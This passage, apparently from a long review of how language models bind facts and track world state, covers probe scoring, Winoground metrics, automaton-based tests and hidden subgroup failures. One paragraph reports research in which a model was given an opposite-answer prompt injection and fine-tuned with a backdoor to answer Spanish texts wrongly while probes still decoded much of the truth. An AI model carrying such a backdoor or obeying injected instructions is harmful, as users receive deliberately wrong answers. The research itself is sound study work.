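On the Spanish stories, the two methods tie on the Jaccard index, but questioning gets the whole text right (an exact match) 40% of the time and probing 26%. Questioning's errors are concentrated in fewer texts. Among texts with at least one error, the average Jaccard index must be about 0.63 for questioning and 0.70 for probing. Feng and colleagues call the methods comparable on Jaccard and point out the exact-match gap for Spanish. On the English stories, the exact-match gap is wider, at 38 points, although the Jaccard scores differ by only 8.

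Most of the probes' failures on Spanish texts seem to come from wrong items rather than wrong binding. The food probe found exactly the right foods in only 58% of the texts, and the occupation probe found the right occupations in 74%. If the four domain probes' errors are independent, all the items were right in about 35% of texts. Exact match was 26%, so the binding was right in about three quarters of those. If the errors instead fall in the same texts, up to 58% of texts had all the right items, and the binding failed in more than half of those.

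The paper claims that the decoded facts "remain faithful" when the model's answers do not. When the model is instructed to answer the opposite, a form of prompt injection, the claim holds on both scores in the sense that neither changes by more than 0.02. This is a fair test because the instruction came before the text and could have altered every activation after it. But if "faithful" means the decoded facts match the text, the claim depends on which score is used. Even without the instruction, 45% of the English stories and 74% of the Spanish ones had at least one error.

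The two scores differ more in the backdoor experiment. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, after which its answers scored zero on both measures. The probes' Jaccard index fell only from 0.78 to 0.68, still far above the 0.29 obtained with a random binding subspace on Spanish texts, so much of the information about who has what clearly survived the fine-tuning. However, exact match fell from 0.26 to 0.09, so anyone relying on the complete decoded state would be misled about at least one fact in 91% of texts. The fine-tuning may have damaged the model's representation, or it may have moved the activations away from those used to train the probes.

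The gender-bias experiment tests one binding at a time, so strict and partial-credit scoring give the same result. Each text states the occupations and genders of two people, sometimes against stereotype, and the probe checks whether an occupation is more similar to "male" or to "female" in the binding subspace. The probes were significantly less biased than questioning, but both were less accurate when the text went against stereotype, so the decoded facts were not fully faithful to the text. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias affects how the model binds the facts as well as how it answers questions about them.

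The template results also lack a trivial baseline. The templates always mention the two people in the same order, so a rule that gives the first country, food and occupation to the first name would make no binding errors. Feng and colleagues found that their subspace partly tracks this order, and that the model's own answers become fragile when the order is unusual. But when a text said that "the latter" likes cheese and "the former" likes spinach, the similarities followed the meaning rather than the order. In texts about three people, the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second person from the third, so the scores for two people may not carry over to larger situations.

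### Captions with the same words

Tests for models of images and text can be designed so that right and wrong answers differ only in the relation between entities. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) has 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. For instance, one caption describes a tree in a shopping cart and the other a shopping cart in a tree, so a model can't tell which caption fits which image just by recognising the tree and the cart.

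The model gives each caption $C$ and image $I$ a score $s(C, I)$ for how well they match. Three measures follow from the four scores in each example:

- Text score: for each image, the right caption scores higher than the wrong one.
- Image score: for each caption, the right image scores higher than the wrong one.
- Group score: both of these hold, so each correct pair scores higher than each incorrect pair.

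If a model scores the pairs at random, the text and image scores each have a chance level of 25%, because each requires two independent comparisons to be correct. The group score has a chance level of 1/6, because the two correct pairs must score highest of the four, and there are six ways to choose two from four.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Random scores | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
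| VinVL | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| FLAVA (image-text matching) | 32.3 | 20.5 | 14.3 |
| UNITER (large) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |

All the models that Thrush and colleagues tested in 2022 had group scores below chance. This sounds as though they had the relations backwards, but there is a simpler explanation. Suppose a model's score is just the sum of how plausible the caption is and how typical the image is:

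$$s(C, I) = a(C) + b(I)$$

Such a model prefers the same caption for both images. It picks the right caption for one of the two images, so it scores 50% when each choice is counted separately, but its text, image and group scores are all zero. Random scores do better because they don't consistently favor one caption or image. Most of the models got a group score of zero on examples whose images came from the same photo series, which Thrush and colleagues attribute to always choosing one image, or one caption, over the other.

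A low score can also have other causes. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) reports that a later analysis found that 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. Failures on these examples may have little to do with binding.

### The reply that the group score is too strict

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score underestimates models. Their alternative, the group matching score, requires only that the correct pairing has the higher total. For two images and two captions, the condition is

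$$s(C_0, I_0) + s(C_1, I_1) > s(C_0, I_1) + s(C_1, I_0)$$

Suppose a model gives the correct pairs scores of 0.9 and 0.5 and the incorrect pairs 0.7 and 0.6. The model fails the group score because 0.5 is lower than both incorrect scores, but it passes group matching because the correct scores add up to 1.4 and the incorrect ones to 1.3.

Besides being lenient, this measure cancels out any preference for one caption or one image, because each preference appears once on each side of the inequality. This leaves only the part of the score that depends on the combination of caption and image, which is the part that could reflect binding. The additive model above has no such part, so it gets an exact tie.

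However, group matching is also much easier to pass by luck, since random guessing succeeds half the time. The table shows Winoground scores, with figures in brackets rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100.

| | Group score | Group matching |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85.5 (83) | not measured |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8 (64) | 91.4 (83) |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.3 (−8) | 67.0 (34) |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.3 (−11) | 60.0 (20) |

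The result for SigLIP-B16, a small model that compares images with captions, rises by 57 points, 33 of which come from the change in the chance level. The other 24 points show that the model's scores contain some information about relations. The group score missed this information because the model is biased toward particular captions and images.

Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's score of 91.4 as the first result above estimated human performance. But that score is for group matching, while the human figure of 85.5 is a group score. Any example that passes the group score also passes group matching, so people would get at least 85.5 on group matching and probably more. After rescaling, GPT-4.1's matching score and the human group score are the same. People also judged one image and one caption at a time, and Thrush and colleagues suspect they would do substantially better if they saw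 both images and both captions together.

Zhu and colleagues partly answer this objection by letting the model choose the more likely pairing in each group and fine-tuning it on that choice, after which its ordinary group score equals its matching score. The procedure needs no labels, but it uses the knowledge that each group's two images and two captions match one to one. When they removed the grouping and had SigLIP-B16 match all the images to all the captions at once, its accuracy was 44.4%.

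The full method, test-time matching, repeats the fine-tuning over several rounds, starting with the pairings the model is most confident about. It raised SigLIP-B16's score on Winoground from 67.0 to 72.5. It also improved results on tests with one image and several captions. The two measures are the same on those tests, so a more lenient score cannot explain the gains.

Group matching is the better test of whether a model has any information about the relation. But somebody who shows the model one photograph and asks whether a caption is true needs the reliability that the group score measures. GPT-4.1 scored well above every model from 2022 on that stricter measure, and about 16 points below people. Several generations of models have come out since GPT-4.1's release in April 2025, so the best current models probably do better.

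### How language models look up a binding

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), a study of text, suggests why binding gets harder as situations grow. It identifies three mechanisms that models use to answer questions about lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". The positional mechanism finds the place in the list that the question is about and retrieves what is there. The lexical mechanism uses the name in the question to find the item paired with it. The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the answer.

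To separate these, they ran a model on two lists and copied the activations at the last token from one run into the other. In one example, the list above comes with a question about Tim. In the other list, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. After the copying, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original list, if it relies on position. It should answer "ale" if it relies on the name, and "pie" if it relies on a pointer to the answer.

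In longer lists, with 20 groups of three linked items, position controlled the answer near the beginning and the end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers were items next to the one that position indicated. The pattern held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A formal model that combined all three mechanisms agreed 95% with the language models' predicted probabilities, so the account is fairly complete for this kind of list.

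This fits the results of Feng and colleagues, whose binding subspace partly tracked order and separated two people better than three. It also means that a test with two people measures the easiest case of binding. If the model looks bindings up only when a question requires them, no single activation needs to contain them all. Consistent with this, Tang and colleagues found that the last token in Llama-3.1-70B did not consistently encode the contents of every box. The same was true of the smaller CodeLlama.

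*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measures how many bindings models can recall. Each text assigns one task to each of $K$ people and then asks for one person's task. The paper's threshold is the smallest $K$ at which recall falls below the midpoint between the model's score with a single pair and 0.04, the score for guessing among all possible tasks.

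A model that can identify which tasks occur in the text, but not whose they are, would score above 0.04, because picking at random among the $K$ tasks present is right $1/K$ of the time. At $K = 2$ its accuracy would be 0.5, just below the midpoint of 0.52 for a model with perfect single-pair recall, so its threshold would be 2. The median threshold for 17 models with older training methods was hardly better, at 3, while the median for 12 newer models was 16.

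Irrelevant text between the list and the question lowered recall further. With eight pairs and no filler, recall in eight models ranged from 0.27 to 0.96. After 256 tokens of filler, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.31, with a median of 0.20, while guessing among the eight tasks would give 0.125. All these models are open and have at most 12 billion parameters, so the figures cannot be assumed to apply to the largest current models.

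A probe can also find a binding in activations from which the model doesn't retrieve it. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and decoded the characters' traits from its activations. The activations on the words describing one character encoded that character's trait and, in a largely separate set of directions, the previous character's trait. If Alice is tall and Bob is described next, a probe can decode Alice's height from the activations on the words describing Bob.

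Changing the activations on Alice's words altered the model's answer to who is tall, but changing those on Bob's words had almost no effect. The model did use the copy on Bob's words for other purposes, such as working out who came after Alice or whether two neighbours had opposite traits. A high probe score on Bob's words would therefore accurately reflect what the activations contain but would be misleading about how the model answers questions.

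Bogdan and Lindsey also wrote sentences that seem to require two bindings on one word, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." They asked models what each person prepares and consumes, with food and drinks as the possible answers. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance (50%), and much larger open models often failed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, frontier models in late 2025, mostly succeeded. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, so the difficulty comes from the shared word, not the facts.

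Bogdan and Lindsey warn that even 75% accuracy is not evidence of success on this test. A model could store one binding for "food" and one for "drinks", answer those two questions correctly and guess the other two, which gives $(2 + 2 \cdot \tfrac12)/4 = 75\%$. If the two guesses are independent, that model gets all four questions right for only a quarter of the texts. A model that completely understood half of the texts and guessed on the rest would also average 75%, but it would get all four questions right for slightly more than half of the texts.

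## Whether separate correct answers come from one state

Suppose a model reads that Ana carried the key into the kitchen. Asked three questions, it answers that Ana has the key, that Ana is in the kitchen and that the key is in the garage. Per-fact scoring counts two answers right and one wrong, but no situation makes all three true. If the model had derived every answer from one representation of the situation, the answers might all be wrong, but they would be consistent with each other. Even three correct answers would not show that the model works this way, because it might have produced each one separately, and its answer to a fourth question might contradict them.

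In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised a test for whether a model's separate correct answers come from one state. The test needs only the model's outputs.

### The world as a finite automaton

The test applies to worlds that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. An automaton has a finite number of states, a list of possible moves, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and move. An illegal move leads to a reject state that nothing can leave. For a taxi in Manhattan, each state consists of the current intersection and the destination, and the moves are compass directions.

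Write $L^W(q)$ for the set of continuations, of any length, that are legal from state $q$, and $L^m(s)$ for the set that the model permits after the sequence of moves $s$. Language models give every token some probability, so "permits" means that every move in the continuation has a probability above a small threshold, usually 0.01. The model recovers the automaton if

$$L^m(s) = L^W(q)$$

for every state $q$ and every sequence $s$ that leads to it. Two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, must then permit the same continuations, just as they would if the model read its moves off a single state.

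Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the automaton if and only if it permits all the legal next moves, and no others, after every legal sequence. A continuation is legal if each of its moves is legal in the state that the earlier moves produced, so a model that is right about every single move is right about every continuation. The converse holds because a single move is a continuation of length one.

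A model can be nearly always right without having nearly recovered the automaton. The paper's counterexample is a game called cumulative Connect-4. Players drop disks into seven columns that hold $n$ disks each, continuing until the board is full, even if somebody gets four in a row. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is legal unless its column is full.

Now take a predictor that always gives each column a probability of 1/7. With $n = 1000$, a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, so the share of states in which no column is full is

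$$\left(\tfrac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993$$

In these states, every move the predictor permits is legal. It therefore outputs a legal move in more than 99% of states, although it has no information about the board. Its errors occur in exactly the states where the number of disks matters.

Suppose two boards differ only in the first column, which holds 400 disks on one and 500 on the other. Any sequence of up to 500 moves is legal on both boards or on neither, so telling them apart takes 501 disks in the first column. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, some continuation is legal from only one of them. But the theorem does not limit how long that continuation must be, and a next-move test checks only continuations of length one.

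The Myhill-Nerode interior of two states is the set of continuations that are legal from both. The boundary is the set of continuations that are legal from the first state but become illegal from the second at their last move. For one pair of boards that Vafa and colleagues examine, the shortest continuations in the boundary are 4 moves long, yet about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves do not distinguish the boards.

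### Compression and distinction

A model has a boundary of its own. For two sequences $s_1$ and $s_2$, it consists of the shortest continuations that the model permits after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Comparing it with the true boundary gives three scores:

- Compression: for two sequences that lead to the same state, the score is 1 if the model's boundary is empty, as it should be, and 0 otherwise.
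- Distinction recall: for two sequences that lead to different states, the share of the true boundary that the model permits after the first and rejects after the second.
- Distinction precision: for the same pairs, the share of the model's boundary that really is legal from the first state and illegal from the second.

In cumulative Connect-4, playing columns 1, 1, 2 leads to the same state as playing 1, 2, 1, so a model that permits different continuations after these two openings fails the compression test. The uninformed predictor permits the same continuations after every opening, so it scores perfectly on compression but has zero distinction recall.

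Compression is a strict score. A model has too many possible continuations to list, so the researchers sampled 30 from the model after the first sequence and checked whether it also permitted them after the second. A pair fails if the model rejects even one move in any continuation. If a model wrongly rejected one legal move in a thousand, independently each time, 30 continuations of 30 moves would all pass only about 41% of the time. In practice the rejections must cluster in certain pairs, because the researchers report that the score is not very sensitive to the number of samples. If errors were independent, the score would fall steeply as that number grew.

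### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets and trained transformers on routes through it. Each route gives an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One training set contained shortest paths, another contained shortest paths with distances randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks.

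| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

All three models do very well on the usual tests, which are in the first two columns. The models also found valid routes for 96% to 99% of new trips, and 97% of the shortest-paths model's routes were the shortest. But even the random-walk model failed compression for half of the states, though it scored 100% when the researchers compared only single next moves.

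For the last column, they replaced half of the model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a possible way to the destination. With detours at just 1% of turns, only 66% of the shortest-paths model's routes were valid. Its training routes averaged about 40 turns, and roughly two thirds of routes of that length would contain no detour, so almost any detour must have made the route invalid.

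They also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, adding a street wherever a route took a turn that doesn't exist. This map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a control, they corrupted correct routes at the model's error rate, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. The model's mistakes are therefore not just random errors in writing out directions.

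### Othello and seating puzzles

The metrics also distinguished between two Othello models that had scored about equally on the usual tests. Both come from *Emergent World Representations*, one trained on randomly generated games and the other on championship games.

| Othello model | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
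| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The synthetic result is the paper's best evidence that next-move training can produce a model whose answers look as if they came from one state.

The low scores are harder to interpret, because a legal move can be unlikely. Champions avoid terrible moves, so a perfect predictor of championship play would give many legal moves a probability below 0.01 and lose points. The same problem affects shortest-path routes, but not random walks or random games, which contain every kind of legal move. This objection does not apply to the detour results, because the models made illegal moves in those tests.

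Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about who sits where among three people. Here each state of the automaton is an information state, the set of seating arrangements that the statements leave open. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements allowed only one arrangement. But its compression score was only 0.21, so when two sets of statements left the same arrangements open, it usually judged some further statement acceptable after one set and contradictory after the other. This score is strict too. Each pair involved up to five further statements, and if agreements were independent, a 73% chance of agreement on each statement would be enough to produce 0.21.

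### A faithful map inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk taxi model's activations and came to a different conclusion about its map. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over rides that were there. Comparing new activations with these averages identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. A probe given the current position and a legal move found the right next intersection 89.2% of the time, so the activations encode streets as well as intersections.

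The model also uses this information. The researchers edited the activations to move the taxi's encoded position to another intersection one turn away from the destination. For 94.0% of the intersections they could test, the model chose the correct turn for the new position in more than half of the trials.

They then examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection. The failures arose later, in the continuations. When the researchers kept the opening routes but lengthened the continuations by moving the destination further away, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the openings still decoded correctly in 99.8% of cases.

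Their explanation is that the model packs thousands of intersections into a small number of dimensions, where the patterns for different intersections overlap. The signal for the correct position weakens when a ride has already been long but is still far from its destination, which almost never happens in the training data. The signal for a wrong intersection can then become the strongest, and the model may take a turn that is legal only there. Strengthening the signal for the correct position after every move raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691.

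This is a strong reply to the claim that the random-walk model has an incoherent map. A failed compression test does not show that the model placed the taxi in two different positions. However, compression stayed well below 1 even with the correct position reinforced, and a passenger whose taxi gets lost halfway gains little from a good internal map. The reply does not rescue the other models either. For those trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths, only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections reached 90% decoding accuracy. (The location probe in the 2024 paper scored above 0.9 for similar models, but that figure is an average over test examples, while this one counts the intersections that pass a threshold.)

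### How a model extends a new task

In the follow-up *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model relies on the state when it learns something new. They gave every Othello board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a model on a few labelled games. If the model organises games by position, it should give the same label to any two new games that end in the same position. One score measures how consistently it does this, and another measures how well it distinguishes different positions. For both scores, 0 means no information and 1 is perfect.

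A transformer pretrained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. A transformer without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to play legal moves evidently did not teach the first model to use the board as the basis for a new task.

The model seems to have learned something coarser than the exact board. A model of another design, Mamba, fine-tuned to write out the board, produced many wrong boards that had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. Across all the designs tested, models also gave more similar labels to different boards when those boards allowed the same moves. A wrong board with the right legal moves is as good as the true board for choosing a legal move, but it can be wrong about who is ahead.

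Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar activations. This grouping limits the damage when the model confuses two intersections, because the next turn is usually legal at both. The model also has a separate pattern for each intersection, so grouping by legal moves does not prove that a model lacks the finer state.

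The follow-up also describes a transformer that predicted the positions of orbiting planets almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) above 0.9999. After the model was fine-tuned to predict gravitational force, its answers implied a different, nonsensical force law for each of five samples of solar systems.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace this failure to the model's design. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly ($R^2 \approx 0.86$), and without accurate positions it could not calculate distances or forces. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training inputs so that the model would tolerate its own small errors. With a long history of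 positions, the transformer then fitted an ellipse through them, as Kepler did. When restricted to the most recent positions, it represented Newtonian forces.

Over short time steps, a planet's last two positions determine the next one, so restricting the history pushes the model towards the state that Newton's laws use. The researchers had to know this in advance, and they tested only one planet with a fixed sun. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn this compact state, but can also predict well without one when it has access to a long history.

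Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, make the same point about transformers in general. Attention lets the model look up any earlier token whenever it needs to, so ordinary training does not push it to summarise the past. They call a summary $b_t$ of the tokens $X_{1:t}$ a belief state if it predicts the future as well as the full history does:

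$$\mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid b_t] = \mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid X_{1:t}]$$

for every bounded function $f$ of the future tokens. Their remedy is to train the model to predict its own next activations as well as the next token, using only its current activations and that token. They prove that a model that does both perfectly has a belief state at every step.

Beckmann and colleagues tried this on a smaller random-walk taxi model. The share of streets that a probe could recover rose from 81.9% to 94.8%, but compression rose only from 0.523 to 0.556. A model's internal map can therefore improve while its score on the behavioural test barely changes.

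### Seven boxes and the remove tag

Language models that read ordinary sentences also seem to look things up instead of keeping a complete record. The evidence comes from Kim and Schuster's task, in which a text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes objects being put in, removed or moved. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

Tang and colleagues found that, at the last word of that sentence, CodeLlama-13B's activations encode the contents of the box in question but not the location of every object. Probes for whether the text mentioned an object did well, so the activations do contain information about the other objects, but not about which box each one is in.

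The model seems to collect all the relevant information at once when it reaches the question, rather than working through the changes in order. If it updated the contents of the queried box step by step from layer to layer, earlier contents should be easiest to decode in earlier layers, but they were not.

This makes removals a problem, because the model has to avoid naming an object that the text links to the box. Tang and colleagues found a "remove tag" in the activations on the words of the removal instruction. A probe could decode the tag at the object's name and at the box number, but the object returned to the model's answers only when the tag was erased at the object's name. The tag therefore marks the hat as removed but doesn't record that it was removed from Box 0. This shortcut always works in the original task, because no two boxes contain the same kind of object.

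The researchers predicted that the shortcut would fail in three situations and wrote 300 texts for each. The table shows how often the model wrongly left the object out of its answer.

| New test case | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes the hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one of them | 56% | 27% |
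| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The pills are the clearest test. A reader told to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it might reasonably suppose the hat is gone. The 70B model's 1% on the peach shows that it can take the order of events into account, at least when an object comes back. Erasing the tag in one layer restored the missing object in 66% of CodeLlama's failures with the hat and 73% with the pills, but only 24% with the peach, where the model also has to get the order right.

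A high score on the original task would therefore have been misleading in the same way as the legal moves in Connect-4. The shortcut gives the right answer in every situation in the test, so only a situation outside the test can reveal it.

The probe results are limited because CodeLlama did poorly at the task. Without examples in the prompt, it named the exact contents of a non-empty box in only 2% to 29% of cases, depending on how many times that box had changed. Llama-3.1-70B did better, at 26% to 56% with empty boxes included, but its activations did not consistently encode every box either. We can't infer much from either result about a model that gets nearly every box right.

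### Computing facts on demand

Arguably, a model doesn't need a standing record of all seven boxes. A transformer keeps its activations for every earlier word, so it can go back to the text for each question. If it does this correctly, its answers will all be right and consistent with each other. The theorem about next moves implies that a model that computes every move on demand without error has recovered the automaton as fully as a model with a stored state, and no test of outputs could then tell the two apart.

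The reply is sound for a perfect model, but for an imperfect one the two designs can differ in what the activations contain before the model reads the question, which errors occur together, and what happens when an experimenter edits a stored fact.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, offer a criterion that helps to state the difference. A network uses a world model if its calculation splits into two steps, one that derives the state of the world from the input and one that derives the output from that state alone. For questions about a text $x$, this would mean

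$$\text{answer}(x, q) = g(z(x), q)$$

where $z(x)$ is the state and does not depend on the question $q$. In a model that reads from left to right, however, the activations on the text can never depend on a question that comes later. The stored activations as a whole would therefore always qualify as $z(x)$, even if they recorded nothing but the words. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions to exclude trivial cases. For the boxes, a natural one is that $z(x)$ must already include the effects of the changes, so that a simple probe can read off where each object is now.

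Probing a model's activations before it reads the question directly tests whether it has already computed the state or computes it on demand. Tang and colleagues could not decode a box's current contents from the activations on the instructions that changed the box, which favours computing on demand. However, they used linear probes, and the Othello studies showed that a linear probe can miss a state if the researchers label it differently from how the model encodes it.

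Errors are a less reliable guide. If a model has one stored state and it is wrong about the key, every answer that depends on the key should be wrong in a matching way. A model that answers each question separately may instead place the key in two boxes at once. But matching errors do not prove that there is a stored state. If a remove tag suppressed the pill completely, the model would leave it out of its answer for every box, and the seven answers would describe a perfectly possible situation with no pills, although the model had never assembled one. (Whether coherence of this kind is necessary for belief is a separate question.)

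Editing a stored fact gives stronger evidence, because if several kinds of answer depend on that fact, changing it before the question should change all of them consistently. Beckmann and colleagues did something similar when they moved the taxi's encoded position, but they checked only the next turn. For the boxes, an experimenter could edit the stored location of the apple and then ask where it is, what its old box contains and what its new box contains. If only one of the three answers changed, that would count against a shared state.

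### Right answers with wrong states behind them

Another approach is to ask the model for the state as well as the answer. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the opening moves of real chess games and asked for the resulting board. They scored each board by playing random sequences of four legal moves from it and counting how many would also be legal on the true board. The average fell from about 0.6 after 5 moves of the game to about 0.015 after 50. Yet the model's own next move was nearly always legal, even in long games.

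They chose this score because comparing squares can be too generous. A board that is correct except for a missing king has 63 of 64 squares right, or 98.4%, even though a chess game couldn't continue from it. The new score is harsh because it multiplies over moves. If the proportion of legal moves in common is the same at every step, a score of 0.015 over four moves corresponds to about 0.35 per move. A model may also know more about a position than it can write down in chess notation, so a bad board is weaker evidence that the model doesn't represent the position than a good board is that it does.

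*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to forecasting. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations trade, expand and fight. Models read reports from the game and predict quantities such as a civilisation's treasury many turns later. In one experiment, five models also had to predict the same quantities a quarter, half and three quarters of the way there, either by listing them or by writing a program that simulates the game. The game engine records the true values, so the researchers could check every prediction.

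Between 4.7% and 9.5% of predictions beat a simple trend line on the final value but not on the intermediate ones. These are shares of all predictions, so the share among predictions that beat the trend line on the final value must be higher. Some of these cases are probably luck, because the game is partly random and a forecast can get the intermediate values wrong and still be close on the final one. Comparing them with predictions that beat the trend line only on the intermediate values would help separate luck from systematic failure.

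The benchmark also tests whether models can infer facts that the reports leave out, such as how aggressive each civilisation is. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at forecasting quantities under the main test conditions, but it ranked the civilisations' hidden traits no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 was slightly worse at forecasting but clearly better at ranking the traits. A model can evidently forecast a trend well without having worked out what causes it.

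## Averages that hide failures of one kind

Suppose a model reads 1,000 short stories with 20 facts each and gets all 20 right in 950 of them. In the other 50, somebody moves an object twice, and the model always leaves the object where the first move put it. The model's whole-state score is 95%, yet it can't follow a second move.

Strict scoring and partial credit combine the facts within a situation differently, but researchers then average either score over all the situations in a test set, and this second average hides the failure. Per-fact accuracy in the example is 99.75%, because each failed story contains only one wrong fact. Comparing the two scores doesn't reveal the failure either. The product rule predicts a whole-state score of $0.9975^{20} \approx 0.951$, close to the actual 0.95, so the effective number of units is about 20 and the errors look independent.

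### What an overall score leaves open

If a kind of situation makes up a share $w$ of the test set and the overall score is $S$, the score on that kind can be as low as

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1-S}{w}\right)$$

A model that scores 95% overall must get at least 90% right on a kind of item that makes up half the test set, but it needs only 50% on a kind that makes up a tenth. It could fail every item of a kind that makes up 5% or less.

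The overall score also depends on how common each kind of story is in the test. The same model would score 60% if two in five stories contained a double move. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a real system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It was wrong about 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Testing it only on light-skinned faces would have raised its measured accuracy.

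Rankings can also change with the mix of items. *Dual Exam* (2026) tests AI agents on 1,088 items, 48% of them physical tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks sixth on the overall index but second when the four domains are weighted equally, while GPT 6 Astra ranks first either way.

In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose publishing a measure of how evenly a model's performance is spread over a benchmark's subdomains, though somebody has to define those subdomains first. Across 19 benchmarks and five model families, they found that benchmarks with uneven performance were more likely to overstate how broadly competent a model is.

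### Kinds that nobody had labelled

Some of the clearest evidence comes from medical imaging and predates current language models. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses "hidden stratification" to mean that the data contain unrecognised subgroups, on which a model may do much worse than its average.

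They examined a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. A chest drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worst on the untreated patients, whose lives were at risk. About 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain. (The figures don't quite fit together. If all three used the same comparison images, the overall AUC would be the weighted average, 0.91.)

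A model for detecting hip fractures had a similar weakness. It found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 that ran through the neck of the thigh bone. By these figures, it missed about 12 fractures, roughly seven of them in the neck of the thigh bone.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the groups in advance and label the test images, a reviewer can look for patterns in the model's mistakes, or a program can cluster the images by the model's activations and compare error rates. A radiologist reviewing the mistakes discovered the problem with chest drains after noticing how many of the missed cases had none. Clustering would also have suggested the problem, since 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. But on X-rays of bones and joints,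 clustering barely separated the cases of joint degeneration, on which the model performed worst.

For the stories, a list of groups made in advance would reveal the failure only if its author thought to group them by number of moves. Knowing how a model works can also suggest groups. Tang and colleagues, for example, used the remove tag to predict which texts would cause errors.

Groups also overlap, so a group's weak score may have another cause. For instance, stories with two moves are probably longer, and length alone might explain the errors. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* deals with this problem in breast X-rays. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of the tissue, made a false negative more likely even after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age.

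Hidden stratification is still a concern in medicine. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI for cancer pathology, recommends reporting results for each subgroup with confidence intervals. According to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, testing on subgroups is an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

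### Altered versions of the same text

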